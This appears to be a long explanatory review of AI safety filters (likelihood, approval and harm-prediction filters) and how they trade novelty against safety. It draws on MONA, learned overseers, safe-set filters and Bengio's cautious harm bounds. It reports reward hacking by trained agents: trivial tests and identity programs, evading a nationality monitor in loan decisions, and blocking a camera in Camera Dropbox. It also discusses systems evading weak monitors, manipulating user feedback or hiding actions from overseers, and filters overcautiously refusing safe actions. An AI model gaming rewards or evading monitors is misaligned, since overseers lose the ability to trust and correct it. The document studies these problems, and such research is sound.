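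That selection works against surprising solutions. If a conventional answer and a surprising one both pass the check, both earn a reward of 1, so D is zero however elegant or useful the surprising one is. Under the formula, odds of 3,000 to 1 against the surprising answer therefore stay at 3,000 to 1 for any λ above zero. The surprising answer can overtake the conventional one only if the reward measures how good a correct answer is, for example by the speed of a program or the length of a proof.

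## Filters that score human approval

An approval filter can pass an action that nobody has taken before, as long as a person can see why it should work. It therefore blocks fewer sensible new actions than a likelihood filter. But it may still block an action whose merits people can't see, such as Move 37, which many experts at first thought was a mistake.

Developers can also use approval during training, so that the system doesn't learn actions a filter would later have to block. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed "approval-directed agents" of this kind in 2014. Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind turned a similar idea into a training method called Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA) and tested it.

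### Training one step at a time

Ordinary reinforcement learning gives an action credit for everything that follows it. In a situation *s*, the system learns to choose the action *a* with the highest

r(s, a) + expected total of later rewards,

where r(s, a) is the reward for the current step. This kind of credit let AlphaGo learn the worth of a stone whose benefit appeared many moves later. It also reaches an early action that prepares a later trick. If easy tests help a model earn a high score for the program it writes next, training makes easy tests more common.

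MONA drops the second term, so the system learns to maximise r(s, a) alone. It then gains nothing from a trick that pays off later, but it gains nothing from honest planning either. A Go program trained this way would learn only from the move that ended the game, because no earlier move brings a reward. To restore foresight, MONA adds an approval score, and the system maximises

r(s, a) + A(s, a).

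Here A(s, a) is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The overseer can be a person, a model of human ratings or a research team, and can take a long time over each judgement because training can pause in the meantime. But the overseer has to predict the action's outcome without observing it.

Some developers already score a model's steps one by one. If training also passes later rewards back to earlier steps, the model can still learn steps that look good but set up a later trick. MONA differs because it doesn't pass later rewards back.

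How good the system can become depends on the overseer. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the overseer knows what perfect play would achieve after every action, MONA produces perfect play. They also prove that with an imperfect expert, if A is exactly the average result the expert would get by taking over after the action, the trained system does at least as well as the expert from every position. Because the system picks the best position for the expert to continue from at every turn, it can end up well ahead of the expert.

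The "exactly" condition is hard to meet. A professional in 2016 would probably have underestimated AlphaGo's chance of winning after Move 37. To find the true figure, the professional would have had to play out many games from that position, and approval would then have depended on outcomes.

MONA also leaves the system with an incentive to mislead the overseer about a single step, as a chatbot does when it flatters a user. In the test-writing task, the model could still write a program that only lists the expected answers. Designers must therefore make each step small enough for the overseer to judge accurately.

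### Three tasks with a planted trick

Farquhar and colleagues built three tasks, each with a trick that took more than one step. In the two tasks for language models, both training methods used the same rewards and differed only in whether a reward at the second step could affect what the model learned about the first.

In one task, Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. A fixed copy of the model scored the tests for correctness, but not for how much of the problem they covered. Ordinary training produced trivial tests. For a problem about sorting a list, the model wrote the same test ten times, using an already sorted list, and a program that returned its input unchanged. The model trained with MONA wrote a program that sorted the list. Over ten runs of each method, MONA's measured score was lower, but its programs did better on tests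 that the model had not written. The researchers had told the model to act as a bad programmer, because otherwise it solved such problems too well to show any improvement.

In the loan task, the model summarised an invented loan application, then accepted or rejected it using only the summary. The researchers wanted decisions that ignored nationality, but they built the data so that nationality always predicted the rewarded answer, while the applicant's finances predicted it only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the summary. The model earned 1 for a rewarded decision and −1 for any other, so using only the finances, it could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. Under ordinary training, the model learned to get round the monitor and scored above 0.4. The MONA model scored about 0.4, and its performance didn't change when the researchers switched the nationality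 on the applications.

In the loan task, all the reward lost under MONA came from behaviour the designers didn't want. The loss was at most 0.6 per decision, the difference between 0.4 and a perfect score of 1. A designer who used the measured reward to estimate the value lost by blocking would have counted it as a real loss.

The last task, Camera Dropbox, was a game with two boxes on a four-by-four grid. The system earned a point for each box it pushed into a hole, but a camera ended the game when it detected a box going in. The system could score with both boxes by first blocking the camera's view with one of them. The researchers calculated approval from how well a policy that played as they intended would be likely to do, then added random errors to the approval scores. They also varied the horizon, which is the number of steps over which the system counts rewards.

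With accurate approval, a one-step horizon led to the intended play, while long horizons led to the trick. As errors in the approval grew, the system needed a longer horizon to do the task at all. Even with large errors, some horizon gave good play without the trick. Researchers who know what the trick looks like can find that horizon easily, but a designer who doesn't know has to guess.

The experiments are good evidence that approval can prevent multi-step tricks. They don't measure how many discoveries approval would prevent, because none of the three tasks contained a good strategy that the overseer would have failed to recognise.

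### Approval based on results

Farquhar and colleagues also tested what happens when approval depends on outcomes. In the loan task, they had a fixed copy of the model make a decision from each summary, and used the reward for that decision as the summary's approval score. The model in training gained nothing from its own later decision, as MONA requires. Even so, the applicants' nationality soon affected the decisions again. A summary now earned approval by leading to a rewarded decision, whether or not a person would have thought it fair.

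The paper lists six ways to set approval, roughly from safest to least safe. The last column below is a guess at whether each would have favoured Move 37 in 2016.

| How the overseer sets approval | Main weakness | Would it favour Move 37? |
|---|---|---|
| Predict whether the action would help the overseer finish the task | The overseer must be able to carry out the whole plan | No |
| Predict how useful the action is if the system continues | The overseer must see why the action helps | Probably not |
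| Ask a stronger predictor, such as a research team or prediction market | The predictor may reward a trick without mentioning it | Depends on the predictor |
| Finish the task personally and score the result | The system may steer the overseer into completing a trick | Yes, if people won more often after it |
| Let the system finish the task in a simulator | Any trick that works in the simulator earns approval | Yes, if AlphaGo won more often after it |
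| Let the system finish the task for real | Same as ordinary training | Yes, if AlphaGo won more often after it |

Farquhar and colleagues expect the second method to be the right choice in many cases, because people can often judge a plan that they couldn't make or carry out. An overseer who trusts the system's record might also approve an action without understanding it. In Go, such an overseer would have approved Move 37, but would also have approved the moves in which KataGo ignored its endangered rings of stones.

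### Giving up moves like Move 37

Farquhar and colleagues concede that reaching Move 37 with MONA would be "difficult, if not impossible", since people did not foresee what the move would achieve. A longer horizon is an imperfect remedy because the benefit of a quiet Go move may appear only 50 or 100 moves later, and in a task with a faulty score, a horizon that long gives the agent many ways to exploit the score.

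They accept the loss because people can't reliably tell a discovery from a trick when the score may be wrong. Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how common each is and how much is at stake. Suppose that a share *g* of the high-scoring strategies that people don't understand are real discoveries, each worth G, and that each of the others does damage L. Letting the system learn all of them pays on average only if

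g > L / (G + L).

In Go, any strategy that wins more games is a discovery, so *g* is 1 and the condition always holds. If a trick does as much harm as a discovery does good, the condition requires more than half of the strategies to be discoveries. If a trick does 50 times as much harm, it requires more than 98%. Outside games, a designer rarely knows *g* and can't estimate it from the system's score, because discoveries and tricks both score well.

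In early 2025 the researchers advised against using MONA on existing systems because they thought the possible damage was still limited. They recommended more monitoring first, but warned that a system trained to satisfy a weak monitor may learn to evade it. An approval filter on a finished system avoids this problem unless developers retrain the system on results it got with the filter in place.

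A filter on a finished system can also record the actions it blocks so that experts can study them, whereas a system trained with MONA may never learn those actions. Training a Go program on professionals' approval would remove Move 37 and many of the small gains that make such programs superhuman.

### Replacing the perfect overseer

In the grid game, approval came from an exact calculation that no real overseer could make. Heath (2026) tested a learned overseer in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*. Heath trained one simple classifier to predict the chance that the system would play as intended and another to predict the chance that it would use the camera trick. The approval score was the first prediction minus the second. The table compares the best run with such an overseer to the original results.

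| Training method | Intended play | Camera trick |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 7.7% | 91.5% |
| MONA with a perfect overseer | 99.9% | 0% |
| MONA with a learned overseer | 11.9% | 0% |

Heath took the first two rows from data the original team released and did not rerun that training. The original runs lasted about a million steps, while the run with the learned overseer lasted 1,536. Most of Heath's settings had only one run each, so chance could have noticeably affected the figures.

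The zero in the last row is weak evidence that learned approval is safe. To use the trick, the system must block the camera and then push two boxes into the hole. A system that pushes in one box only 11.9% of the time would seldom complete this longer sequence, even if the overseer approved of it. Heath also warns that a system that fails at everything cannot cheat. The natural comparison is with ordinary training for the same 1,536 steps. If that also rarely produced the trick, the zero would not be evidence that the overseer prevented it.

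The 11.9% is equally weak evidence that learned approval ruins performance. In the original experiments, the system could still play well with very inaccurate approval if the horizon was suitable, so the short training probably caused much of the shortfall. A run of a million steps could end in good play, cheating or neither.

Even a full-length run would leave the main problem open. The learned overseer had examples of the camera trick to learn from, but the case for MONA is strongest where nobody knows what the trick looks like. The grid also has no surprising good solution, so it can't show whether a learned overseer would recognise one. Heath shows only that a result obtained with a perfect overseer doesn't automatically hold for a learned one.

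### The case for judging by results

David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, draws the opposite lesson from superhuman game programs. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, a 2025 book chapter, he and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argue that relying on human approval keeps a system from surpassing its judges. They call a rating "human prejudgement" when an expert gives it before seeing an action's consequences. Such ratings usually put an "impenetrable ceiling" on performance, they argue, because the system can't discover a better strategy that the rater underappreciates.

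They prefer grounded rewards, which measure what happens in the world. A system that designs stronger materials could earn reward from measured strength, and a language tutor could earn it from exam results. People can still supply the measurement, for example by eating a cake and reporting whether it was tasty. An expert's rating of the recipe is not grounded, because the expert judges the cake before anyone has eaten it.

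One example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2024. It started with about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians and then generated 100 million more by working with a proof checker. The checker accepts any valid proof, however strange, so mathematicians' taste did not limit what the program could learn.

People often recognise good work that they couldn't have produced, as when a mathematician follows a proof that nobody had found before, so "impenetrable" is too strong. The ceiling is set by what raters can recognise, which may be far above what they can do. But people failed to recognise the value of AlphaGo's Move 37, at least in the minutes when someone would have had to approve it.

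A larger difficulty is that Go and formal proof have a score that exactly matches the goal. *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (Byrnes, 2025) applies this objection to one of the chapter's examples, a health assistant whose reward combines heart rate, sleep and steps taken. The assistant could raise the step count by attaching the user's tracker to a paint shaker. If exam results are the reward, a capable enough system might bribe or threaten the examiner.

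For such cases, Silver and Sutton propose a neural network that combines many measurements into a reward and keeps adjusting the combination in response to the user's feedback. If a system told to make paperclips began to cause distress, people's concern would change its reward before it had used up the world's resources. They compare this to how people revise the goals they set each other when they notice someone gaming those goals. They add that this doesn't guarantee perfect alignment, and that people have fewer chances to intervene when systems act alone for long periods.

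Byrnes replies that feedback is one more measurement, which a system could raise by pressuring or manipulating the user. Changing how the measurements are combined doesn't help if every available combination rewards something dangerous. Today, developers can switch a system off, correct its reward and try again, but a system that plans well enough would anticipate this and hide what it was doing. Silver is also cautious about the proposal, saying in a podcast interview that Byrnes quotes, "I don't want to claim that we have the answers".

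User feedback can correct a reward only if someone notices the damage, traces it to the system and can still undo it, as they can with a bad cake. A defender of the proposal could say that the system would be weak early in training, so people would catch its first clumsy attempts at manipulation and train them away. That is plausible for tricks people can see. In the loan task, however, a lender who judged the system by its results would have become more satisfied as the unwanted behaviour grew, and the rejected applicants would not have known why they were rejected.

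Byrnes points out that one group connected with DeepMind wants AI to find effective strategies that humans can't understand, while another such group wants to prevent them. He thinks both are right, because these strategies make a system more capable and less safe. He finds MONA too limiting and expects powerful systems to need long-term goals, but says nobody yet has a reward that would make those systems safe.

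### Do raters prefer familiar answers?

A filter that scores human approval suppresses more novelty if raters mark answers down merely for being unfamiliar. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) call this typicality bias in *Verbalized Sampling*, and they looked for it in HelpSteer, a collection of human ratings of chatbot answers. They took 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings and checked whether the answer rated more helpful was also more predictable to a base model, which is trained to predict text but not on human preferences.

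The more predictable answer usually won. When one base model rated an answer one standard deviation more predictable than its rival, that answer had about a 59% chance of winning, compared with about 41% for the rival. The difference was slightly larger with a second base model.

This bias can turn approval into a hidden likelihood filter. Zhang and colleagues model a rating as

true value + α × ln p(a),

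where p(a) is the answer's probability under the base model and α is the strength of the bias. To see what the bias would do in Go, use the human prior for p(a) and add the KL penalty from the previous section, with strength λ. The surprising move, which people are 3,000 times less likely to play than the conventional one, then draws level only when its true advantage reaches

(λ + α) × ln 3,000.

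If λ and α are both 1 percentage point of win probability, the move needs an advantage of about 16 points, compared with 8 if the raters are unbiased. Setting λ to zero only lowers the requirement to 8 points, because the raters still prefer familiar moves. If the two moves are equally good, training with λ = α = 1 point raises the odds against the surprising one from 3,000:1 to 9,000,000:1.

The HelpSteer estimates, 0.57 and 0.65, can't serve as α in this formula because they use the average predictability of each word or part of a word, while the formula uses the probability of the whole answer. Part of the preference for predictable answers may also be reasonable. Clear answers are often both easier to predict and more helpful, and one of two equally correct answers may be clearer. The comparison also didn't control for length.

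Zhang and colleagues found the same tendency in four more datasets, where the preferred answer was the more predictable one in 54% to 62% of pairs. GPT-4 supplied the ratings in one dataset, and another mixed human ratings with other sources. Raters still chose the less predictable answer in at least 38% of pairs, so approval of chatbot answers is far from a pure filter for predictability. Experts judging actions in their own field could be more attached to convention, as the Go players were, or less.

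A different prompt can recover some of the lost variety. When the researchers asked models for five answers with a probability for each, instead of one answer, creative writing became 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied. The training had made unusual answers rare but had not removed them. But if an approval filter then chooses among the five answers, the same bias can affect the choice.

Many approval filters would use a model of human judgement instead of a person, and the model can add its own errors. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) compared such models with people on answers that differed in features known to bias ratings. It reports that the models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of cases, and suggests that standard training magnifies small quirks in the rating data.

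Training may make a model's writing more predictable without making the model prefer predictable writing. Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, followed two families of small language models through training on example answers and then on pairs of answers ranked by preference. At each stage, the models wrote short stories and judged pairs of stories from the other family. The trained models' stories were less surprising to a base model from the other family, by 7% to 9% in one family and about 24% in the other. But when the models judged which story was better, no trained model's estimated preference for the more predictable one grew by as much as one percentage point. The study used only ten story prompts, so it can't rule out an increase of about five points for the pairs that differed most.

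The wording of the question mattered more. Nik Khah and Bahreini tested whether each judge preferred a story to the same words in random order. Every judge passed when asked which was "better", but every trained judge failed when asked which was "more creative". One trained judge chose the scrambled words 87% of the time. A designer who wants a filter to protect original work could make it worse by asking a small model to look for creativity.

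## Filters that score predicted harm

A harm filter scores only the predicted chance of a specified bad outcome, regardless of how people would act. Control engineers who build one start from a failure set, the states that must never occur. For a car, that might be any contact with the vehicle ahead. In some other states, failure has not happened yet but nothing can reliably prevent it. The remaining states form the safe set, and from each of them at least one course of action avoids failure indefinitely.

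Suppose a car is travelling at 30 metres per second towards stopped traffic and can brake at 6 metres per second squared. It needs 30² / (2 × 6) = 75 metres to stop, so at that speed the safe set ends 75 metres from the traffic. The filter checks the car ten times a second, and 78.1 metres remain. If the car holds its speed until the next check, it travels 3 metres and has 75.1 left, so the filter allows it. If the car accelerates at 3 metres per second squared, it has about the same distance left but needs 76.5 metres to stop, so the filter brakes instead. With 200 metres remaining, the filter would have allowed either action, as well as manoeuvres that no sensible driver would try.

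Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, define a perfect filter of this kind. Let A(s) be the actions that are certain to keep the system inside the largest possible safe set from state *s*. The filter then has two rules:

- If the proposed action is in A(s), execute it unchanged.
- Otherwise, execute some action that is in A(s).

Neither rule depends on human behaviour. An action in A(s) passes even if people would take it only once in 10,000 times, or never. A perfect harm filter therefore makes no false blocks, however strange the system's behaviour becomes.

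### Learning under a perfect filter

Oh and colleagues prove that a system with a perfect safety filter can still learn to perform as well as the best safe strategy, although many researchers have assumed that such filters limit what a system can learn. Any strategy that stays in the safe set earns the same with the filter as without it, because the filter leaves its actions alone. The filter turns any other strategy into a safe one, so the best result available with the filter is the best that any safe strategy can achieve. The system also never fails during training, and a learning algorithm that converges on ordinary problems with fixed rules and bounded rewards still converges with the filter in place.

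If an unsafe strategy would earn more, using the filter means losing the difference. "Safe" is also absolute here, so A(s) excludes even an action with a one-in-a-billion chance of failure. Every action on a real road has some chance of failure, so the safe set would be empty if this definition were applied literally. Engineers avoid this by limiting what the filter must guard against, for example by assuming a maximum braking force for the car ahead. Bajcsy and Fisac note that without good models of people, engineers have traditionally made very pessimistic assumptions, which often make machines overcautious even in ordinary encounters.

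Oh and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated car. One task rewarded it for reaching a goal among pillars, and another for driving fast around a circle inside a square wall. Their stricter filter simulated each proposed action followed by an emergency manoeuvre, and allowed the action only if the car could then come to a safe stop. Over five training runs per task, the filtered car never hit anything. It finished with about the same reward as an unfiltered car on the first task and significantly more on the second. The unfiltered car's attempt ended whenever it hit something, so its training also discouraged collisions. We can therefore infer little from this result about tasks where a dangerous tactic earns more reward.

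### How a learned filter becomes overcautious

Engineers can compute the safe set exactly only for simple systems. Oh and colleagues put the limit at about six continuous variables. The simulated car had more than 40 observations, so they trained neural networks to approximate the safe set and the emergency manoeuvre. Approximation brings back false blocks. For instance, if the manoeuvre in the motorway example brakes at only 3 metres per second squared, the filter has to intervene at 150 metres instead of 75.

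Uncertainty can also lead these filters to block harmless actions. The filter in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) intervenes when the predicted outcome is too close to failure or when the prediction is too uncertain. Like a likelihood filter, it can therefore block an action for being unfamiliar, but here "unfamiliar" means unlike the model's training data, which need not come from people. If the data contain only human demonstrations, the two filters may block many of the same actions.

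A filter may also lack the information to tell safe actions from dangerous ones. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) studied this problem in robots that plan with a world model, a neural network that predicts what will happen next. The network compresses camera images and other readings into a list of numbers called a latent. If the compression leaves out an obstacle, a clear path and a blocked one can produce the same latent, and the filter can then block the dangerous action only by blocking the safe one too.

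To measure the effect, the researchers record many actions, label each as safe or unsafe by its outcome, and group those with similar latents and movements into cells. The overlap is the share of safe actions whose cell also contains an unsafe one. Suppose 300 of 1,000 safe actions are in such mixed cells. A filter that makes one decision per cell and blocks every recorded unsafe action must also block all 300. Its false-block rate on those data is therefore at least 30%, the same as the overlap, and is exactly 30% if it blocks no other safe actions.

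In their experiment, a planner steered a ball through a U-shaped maze with a block in a random place that only the camera could see. If the filter refused an action, the ball braked. An action counted as unsafe if the ball touched a wall or the block during the action or the braking afterwards. The team compared three filters:

- The first read the latent of a world model that had never seen safety labels.
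- The second read the latent of a world model trained partly on the labels.
- The third had its own network for reading the camera, trained only on the labels.

The team set each filter's threshold using the scores of unsafe actions held out of training, so that the filter would accept about 2% of unsafe actions. The table also includes a run with no filter and one with a reference filter that was given the block's exact position.

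| Filter | Overlap | Safe actions refused | Goals reached | Wall contacts | Block contacts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 72% | 37% | 11% |
| Exact position known | – | 26% | 74% | 3% | 0% |
| World model without labels | 96–97% | 30% | 39% | 1% | 3% |
| World model with labels | 94–96% | 32% | 32% | 0% | 1% |
| Separate network | 44–46% | 16% | 72% | 6% | 1% |

The separate network refused about half as many safe actions as the two world-model filters, and with it the planner reached as many goals as with no filter. The runs to the goal used a slightly different version of the network, which refused 19% of safe actions. The trained filters refused fewer safe actions than the overlap because they could give different results for actions in the same cell. Missing information doesn't explain all the refusals, since the filter given the block's exact position still refused 26%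 of safe actions.

The best filter also had the most wall contacts, about nine in 150 episodes, compared with one or two for the first filter and none for the second. Part of the reason may be that the ball kept moving more often with the best filter. In episodes with a reachable goal, the ball reached neither the goal nor the obstacle 61% and 68% of the time with the two world-model filters, compared with 22% for the separate network.

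However, refusing more actions did not protect the ball from every danger. The filter on the world model without labels accepted 15% of the actions that were unsafe because of the block, while the separate network accepted 3%. Both met the 2% target because it is an average over all unsafe actions, most of which were unsafe because of walls. A filter can therefore be overcautious in general and still miss an unusual hazard. These results come from one simulated maze, and the 2% target applied to random actions, which may differ from those a planner proposes.

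### Adding the filter before or after training

Oh and colleagues' proof covers systems that learn with the filter in place. A system that has learned without one may keep proposing actions the filter blocks. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Turning Safety into Competence*, tested both approaches in a game between four-legged robots. In the symmetric version, each robot tries to reach the other's end of a small field. In the asymmetric version, one attacks and the other defends. A robot loses at once if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision.

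The researchers trained a filter against a simulated opponent that tried to make the robot fail, then trained one set of robots with the filter active. They trained four other sets using established methods that discourage unsafe behaviour, and tested each with and without the filter added after training. The table shows the share of games won against all competitors.

| How the robot learned safety | Asymmetric game, no filter | Asymmetric, filter added | Symmetric game, no filter | Symmetric, filter added |
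|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attempt ends at a violation | 68.1% | 46.0% | 56.0% | 51.3% |
| Fixed penalty for violations | 51.4% | 41.6% | 52.8% | 53.5% |
| Penalty that adapts to a violation limit | 63.0% | 49.5% | 37.2% | 44.6% |
| Violation limit on each training update | 22.3% | 30.6% | 37.6% | 40.5% |

Robots trained with the filter won 77.5% of asymmetric games and 76.5% of symmetric games, more than any other group. Adding the filter after training lowered the win rate of three of the four methods in the asymmetric game, but only one in the symmetric game. No change in the symmetric game exceeded 7.4 percentage points, about as large as the variation between training runs.

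The share of games without a violation helps explain the pattern. The win rate rose in the four cases where the added filter raised this share by 13 percentage points or more, and fell in the four where it raised the share by less than 9 points or not at all. A late filter prevents failures but also interrupts play, so a robot that commits many violations can win more often with it, while one that commits fairly few wins less often.

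Training inside the filter did not suppress surprising tactics. Wu and colleagues saw feints and abrupt stop-and-turn moves appear noticeably earlier with this training than with the other methods, probably because the filter steadied the robot while it experimented. Against a human, the robot trained inside the filter succeeded in seven of ten attacks and seven of ten defences, compared with five and six for the next best robot. Ten trials of each are too few to establish such small differences. A policy can also avoid safety violations without being effective. One of the other robots committed no violations in its ten defences but never stopped the human.

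The case for training a system inside a filter is weaker when the filter has errors, because the system may learn to evade it, as Farquhar and colleagues warned about weak monitors. Training gives the system many chances to discover dangerous actions that a learned filter wrongly scores as safe, and those actions may be just as novel as the useful ones.

### A cautious estimate of harm

An AI can practise controlling a ball or a robot in a simulator, where failures do little damage and are easy to recognise. Many other tasks have no reliable simulator, and several theories of how the world works may fit the evidence. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes that a filter should consider many theories and judge an action by whichever plausible theory predicts the most harm from it.

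Each theory starts with a prior probability, and Bayes' rule raises or lowers it according to how well the theory predicted the data. The filter ranks the theories from most to least probable. It keeps a theory if its probability is at least α times the combined probability of that theory and all those ranked above it. It blocks an action if the chance of harm under any kept theory exceeds a limit C.

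Suppose three theories have probabilities of 70%, 25% and 5%, and under them the chance of harm from an unfamiliar action is 0.1%, 0.5% and 40%, respectively. The probability-weighted average is about 2.2%, so a filter that applies a 5% limit to this average allows the action. With α = 0.04, the cautious filter keeps the third theory, because 5% is more than 0.04 × 100%, and blocks the action. With α = 0.1, it drops that theory and allows the action, because the highest remaining estimate is 0.5%.

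The bound holds if α is less than δ times the true theory's prior probability. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true chance of harm never exceeds the highest estimate among the theories the filter keeps. The proof has three steps:

1. The data come from the true theory, so its probability is unlikely to collapse. The chance that it ever falls below δ times its prior is at most δ.
2. If it never falls that far, it stays above α. The combined probability in the filter's test can't exceed 1, so the filter always keeps the true theory.
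3. The highest estimate among the kept theories is then at least as high as the true theory's.

The bound doesn't refer to what people do at any step, but it can still disfavor novel actions. Theories that fit the same data usually make similar predictions about actions that appear often in those data, but their predictions differ more for actions unlike any in the record. The condition on α can also be strict. If the true theory had a prior of one in a million and the designer wants 99% confidence, α must be below one in 100 million, so the filter may have to account for theories that almost nobody would take seriously.

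Bengio and colleagues measured the trade-off in a small game with ten actions. Each action had ten yes-or-no features, a hidden rule determined which features earned rewards, and random noise changed each reward. A reward above a threshold caused an explosion that ended the game, which otherwise lasted 25 turns. The threshold was about the average reward of the best action, so in a typical game that action would cause an explosion roughly half the time.

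Over 10,000 games per setting, a very small α made the filter reject almost every action, so players rarely died but earned little reward. With α near 1, it rejected few actions and players died often. Reward rose as the filter rejected less, but at the loosest limit on harm, 10% per action, early deaths began to reduce it. For middling values of α, the filter did about as well as one that used the average estimate, sometimes with more deaths and less reward. The game had 1,024 equally likely hidden rules, so a guarantee with 95% confidence requires α below about 0.00005, well within the range where the filter is extremely conservative and players earn little.

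The researchers list this overcautiousness as an open problem, since a simple theory might fit any amount of data and still wrongly predict harm from harmless actions. They suggest that a mentor could demonstrate harmless behaviour. The filter would then allow the actions the mentor takes, but it might still block a strange and valuable action that no mentor would demonstrate. They also ask how to stop a system from learning to exploit errors in the risk estimate.

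*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) later develops the idea into a proposed guardrail for other AI systems. A separate AI would estimate the chance of harm from each action and reject the action if that chance is too high. The guardrail could also reject questions about situations it rates as almost impossible, because its estimates are unreliable there. This second rule could block a sound new action merely because the guardrail rated the circumstances as almost impossible.

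*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) addresses the risk that the guardrail itself might mislead people. It proposes training the guardrail only to explain a fixed set of data, with no reward for the effects of its answers, and argues that a guardrail trained this way would be unlikely to underestimate harm in a coordinated way. The work is theoretical, and its safety bound depends on assumptions about training.

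That guardrail withholds an answer if giving it would raise the log-odds of harm too far above the level expected from saying nothing. The odds are the chance of harm divided by the chance of no harm. If the limit is twice the original odds, the guardrail blocks an answer that raises the chance of harm from one in a million to two in a million. If the chance is already 10%, the guardrail allows any answer that keeps it below about 18%. The rule can therefore be very strict about tiny absolute risks of rare disasters, although the method treats all probabilities below a chosen floor as equal. It also assumes that saying nothing is the cautious choice, which is wrong when people need the answer to avoid harm.

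### Who decides what counts as harm

All these filters depend on a definition of harm, which they usually learn from examples labelled safe or unsafe. If "unsafe" means that an expert would have avoided the action, the filter learns to predict experts' disapproval and is therefore an approval filter.

Suppose a team had built a harm filter for AlphaGo in early 2016 by asking professionals which moves they would avoid as too risky. The filter would probably have learned that good players don't make shoulder hits on the fifth line, and blocked Move 37. Suppose instead that the team had labelled a move unsafe if the program won clearly fewer games after it than after the best alternative. This filter would probably have allowed Move 37, because KataGo's evaluation hardly changes after it. But labels based on outcomes can miss dangers that a professional could have labelled correctly at once.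 For example, programs that fail to detect the danger to a ring of stones rarely produce games that reveal it.

The robot game offers a similar choice. Wu and colleagues defined failure as a fall, an exit from the field or a collision that the robot caused, so a feint did not in itself count as a failure. If they had instead asked experienced operators to watch recordings and mark every moment when they would have pressed the stop button, the operators might have marked 900 of 1,000 abrupt turns, even though only 20 ended in a fall. A filter that predicted those marks accurately would give such a turn a 90% chance of "harm", when the real chance of a fall is 2%, and would block a tactic that helps the robot get past its opponent.

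The usual measurements would not reveal the mistake. At least 880 of the marked turns did no damage, but they are labeled unsafe, so refusing them all would not raise the filter's count of safe actions refused. The overlap that Mootz and colleagues measure also relies on the labels being correct. A filter could score perfectly on both measures while blocking nearly every useful turn.

People can define harm without bringing back this problem if they judge outcomes instead of actions. Bajcsy and Fisac describe several ways for a system to learn what counts as failure, including rules that society sets and direct feedback from a user. A user with a severe allergy can tell a cooking assistant which reaction it must prevent without limiting it to familiar recipes. Even physical definitions of harm require some judgement. When two robots collided in the symmetric game, the rules assigned blame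 to the one closing faster on the other, and a different rule would have made different tactics safe.

Outcome labels also depend on accurate records. An action that disables a sensor may leave no trace of the harm that follows, and a filter trained on the record would learn to score the action as safe. Bengio and colleagues point out that the theories "harm occurred" and "harm was recorded" fit the data equally well until the recording first fails. With a small enough α, their cautious filter would probably keep both theories until then. If tampering with the record counts as harm, the filter could block the first attempt.

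## Evidence from outside games

Outside games, an AI's score may not match what people want, a mistake may break something expensive, and a trial may be slow or impossible to repeat. Go has none of these problems, and mathematics largely avoids them.

### Mathematics

*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, December 2026) ranked open mathematical problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. That was more than in 1992 to 2025 combined, and no earlier year had more than four. Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee working with internal Claude models, resolved the Riemann hypothesis, arguably the most famous open problem, on 20 November.

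The planar unit distance problem is a better test of expert judgement than the Riemann hypothesis, whose proof confirmed what most mathematicians already believed. The problem is to find the largest possible number of pairs exactly one unit apart among *n* points on a flat surface. A row of points spaced one unit apart gives n − 1 pairs, and a square grid gives almost 2n. Paul Erdős, who posed the problem in 1946, found a grid in which the count grows slightly faster than *n*. He conjectured that no arrangement could do much better, with the count never exceeding n^(1+o(1)), where o(1) shrinks towards zero as *n* grows.

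In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its models had disproved the conjecture. For some fixed number δ above zero and infinitely many values of *n*, there are arrangements of *n* points with at least n^(1+δ) such pairs. A contributor to *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (2026) writes that Erdős consistently believed the conjecture, no doubt encouraged as decades passed without anyone improving on his grid. Finding the disproof required a serious attempt to refute something he had often said was true. The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* reports that the disproof also required tools from a distant field. An approval filter built from geometers' opinions might therefore have rejected the goal, and a likelihood filter built from their papers might have rejected the method.

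Neither objection would have affected a proof checker. In Lean, a programming language for proofs, a small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from the ones before, however unusual the proof is. *Beyond the Library* (2026) presents a Lean version of the disproof that runs to 14,831 lines. It assumes two earlier theorems, and the team checked by hand that the Lean statements of these theorems matched the published sources. A separate version of roughly 33,000 lines relies on the same two theorems.

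The hand comparison was necessary because the kernel can't check whether a formal statement means what mathematicians intended. A certificate can therefore be valid without solving the original problem. This limitation matters more when many results are released at once. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 372 results from about 4,000 problems it had posed to a model. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that 42% came with a complete Lean certificate, but that four days later nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. OpenAI had already withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14.

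Failed attempts are cheap as well as harmless. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate that the computing for each result cost $100 to $1,000. There were about ten failures for every success, so if the failures cost about the same, OpenAI spent between $1,100 and $11,000 per result. Even at $1,000, an attempt with a 1 in 100 chance of success is worth making if the answer is worth more than $100,000. There is therefore little reason to reject an attempt in advance because experts think it hopeless.

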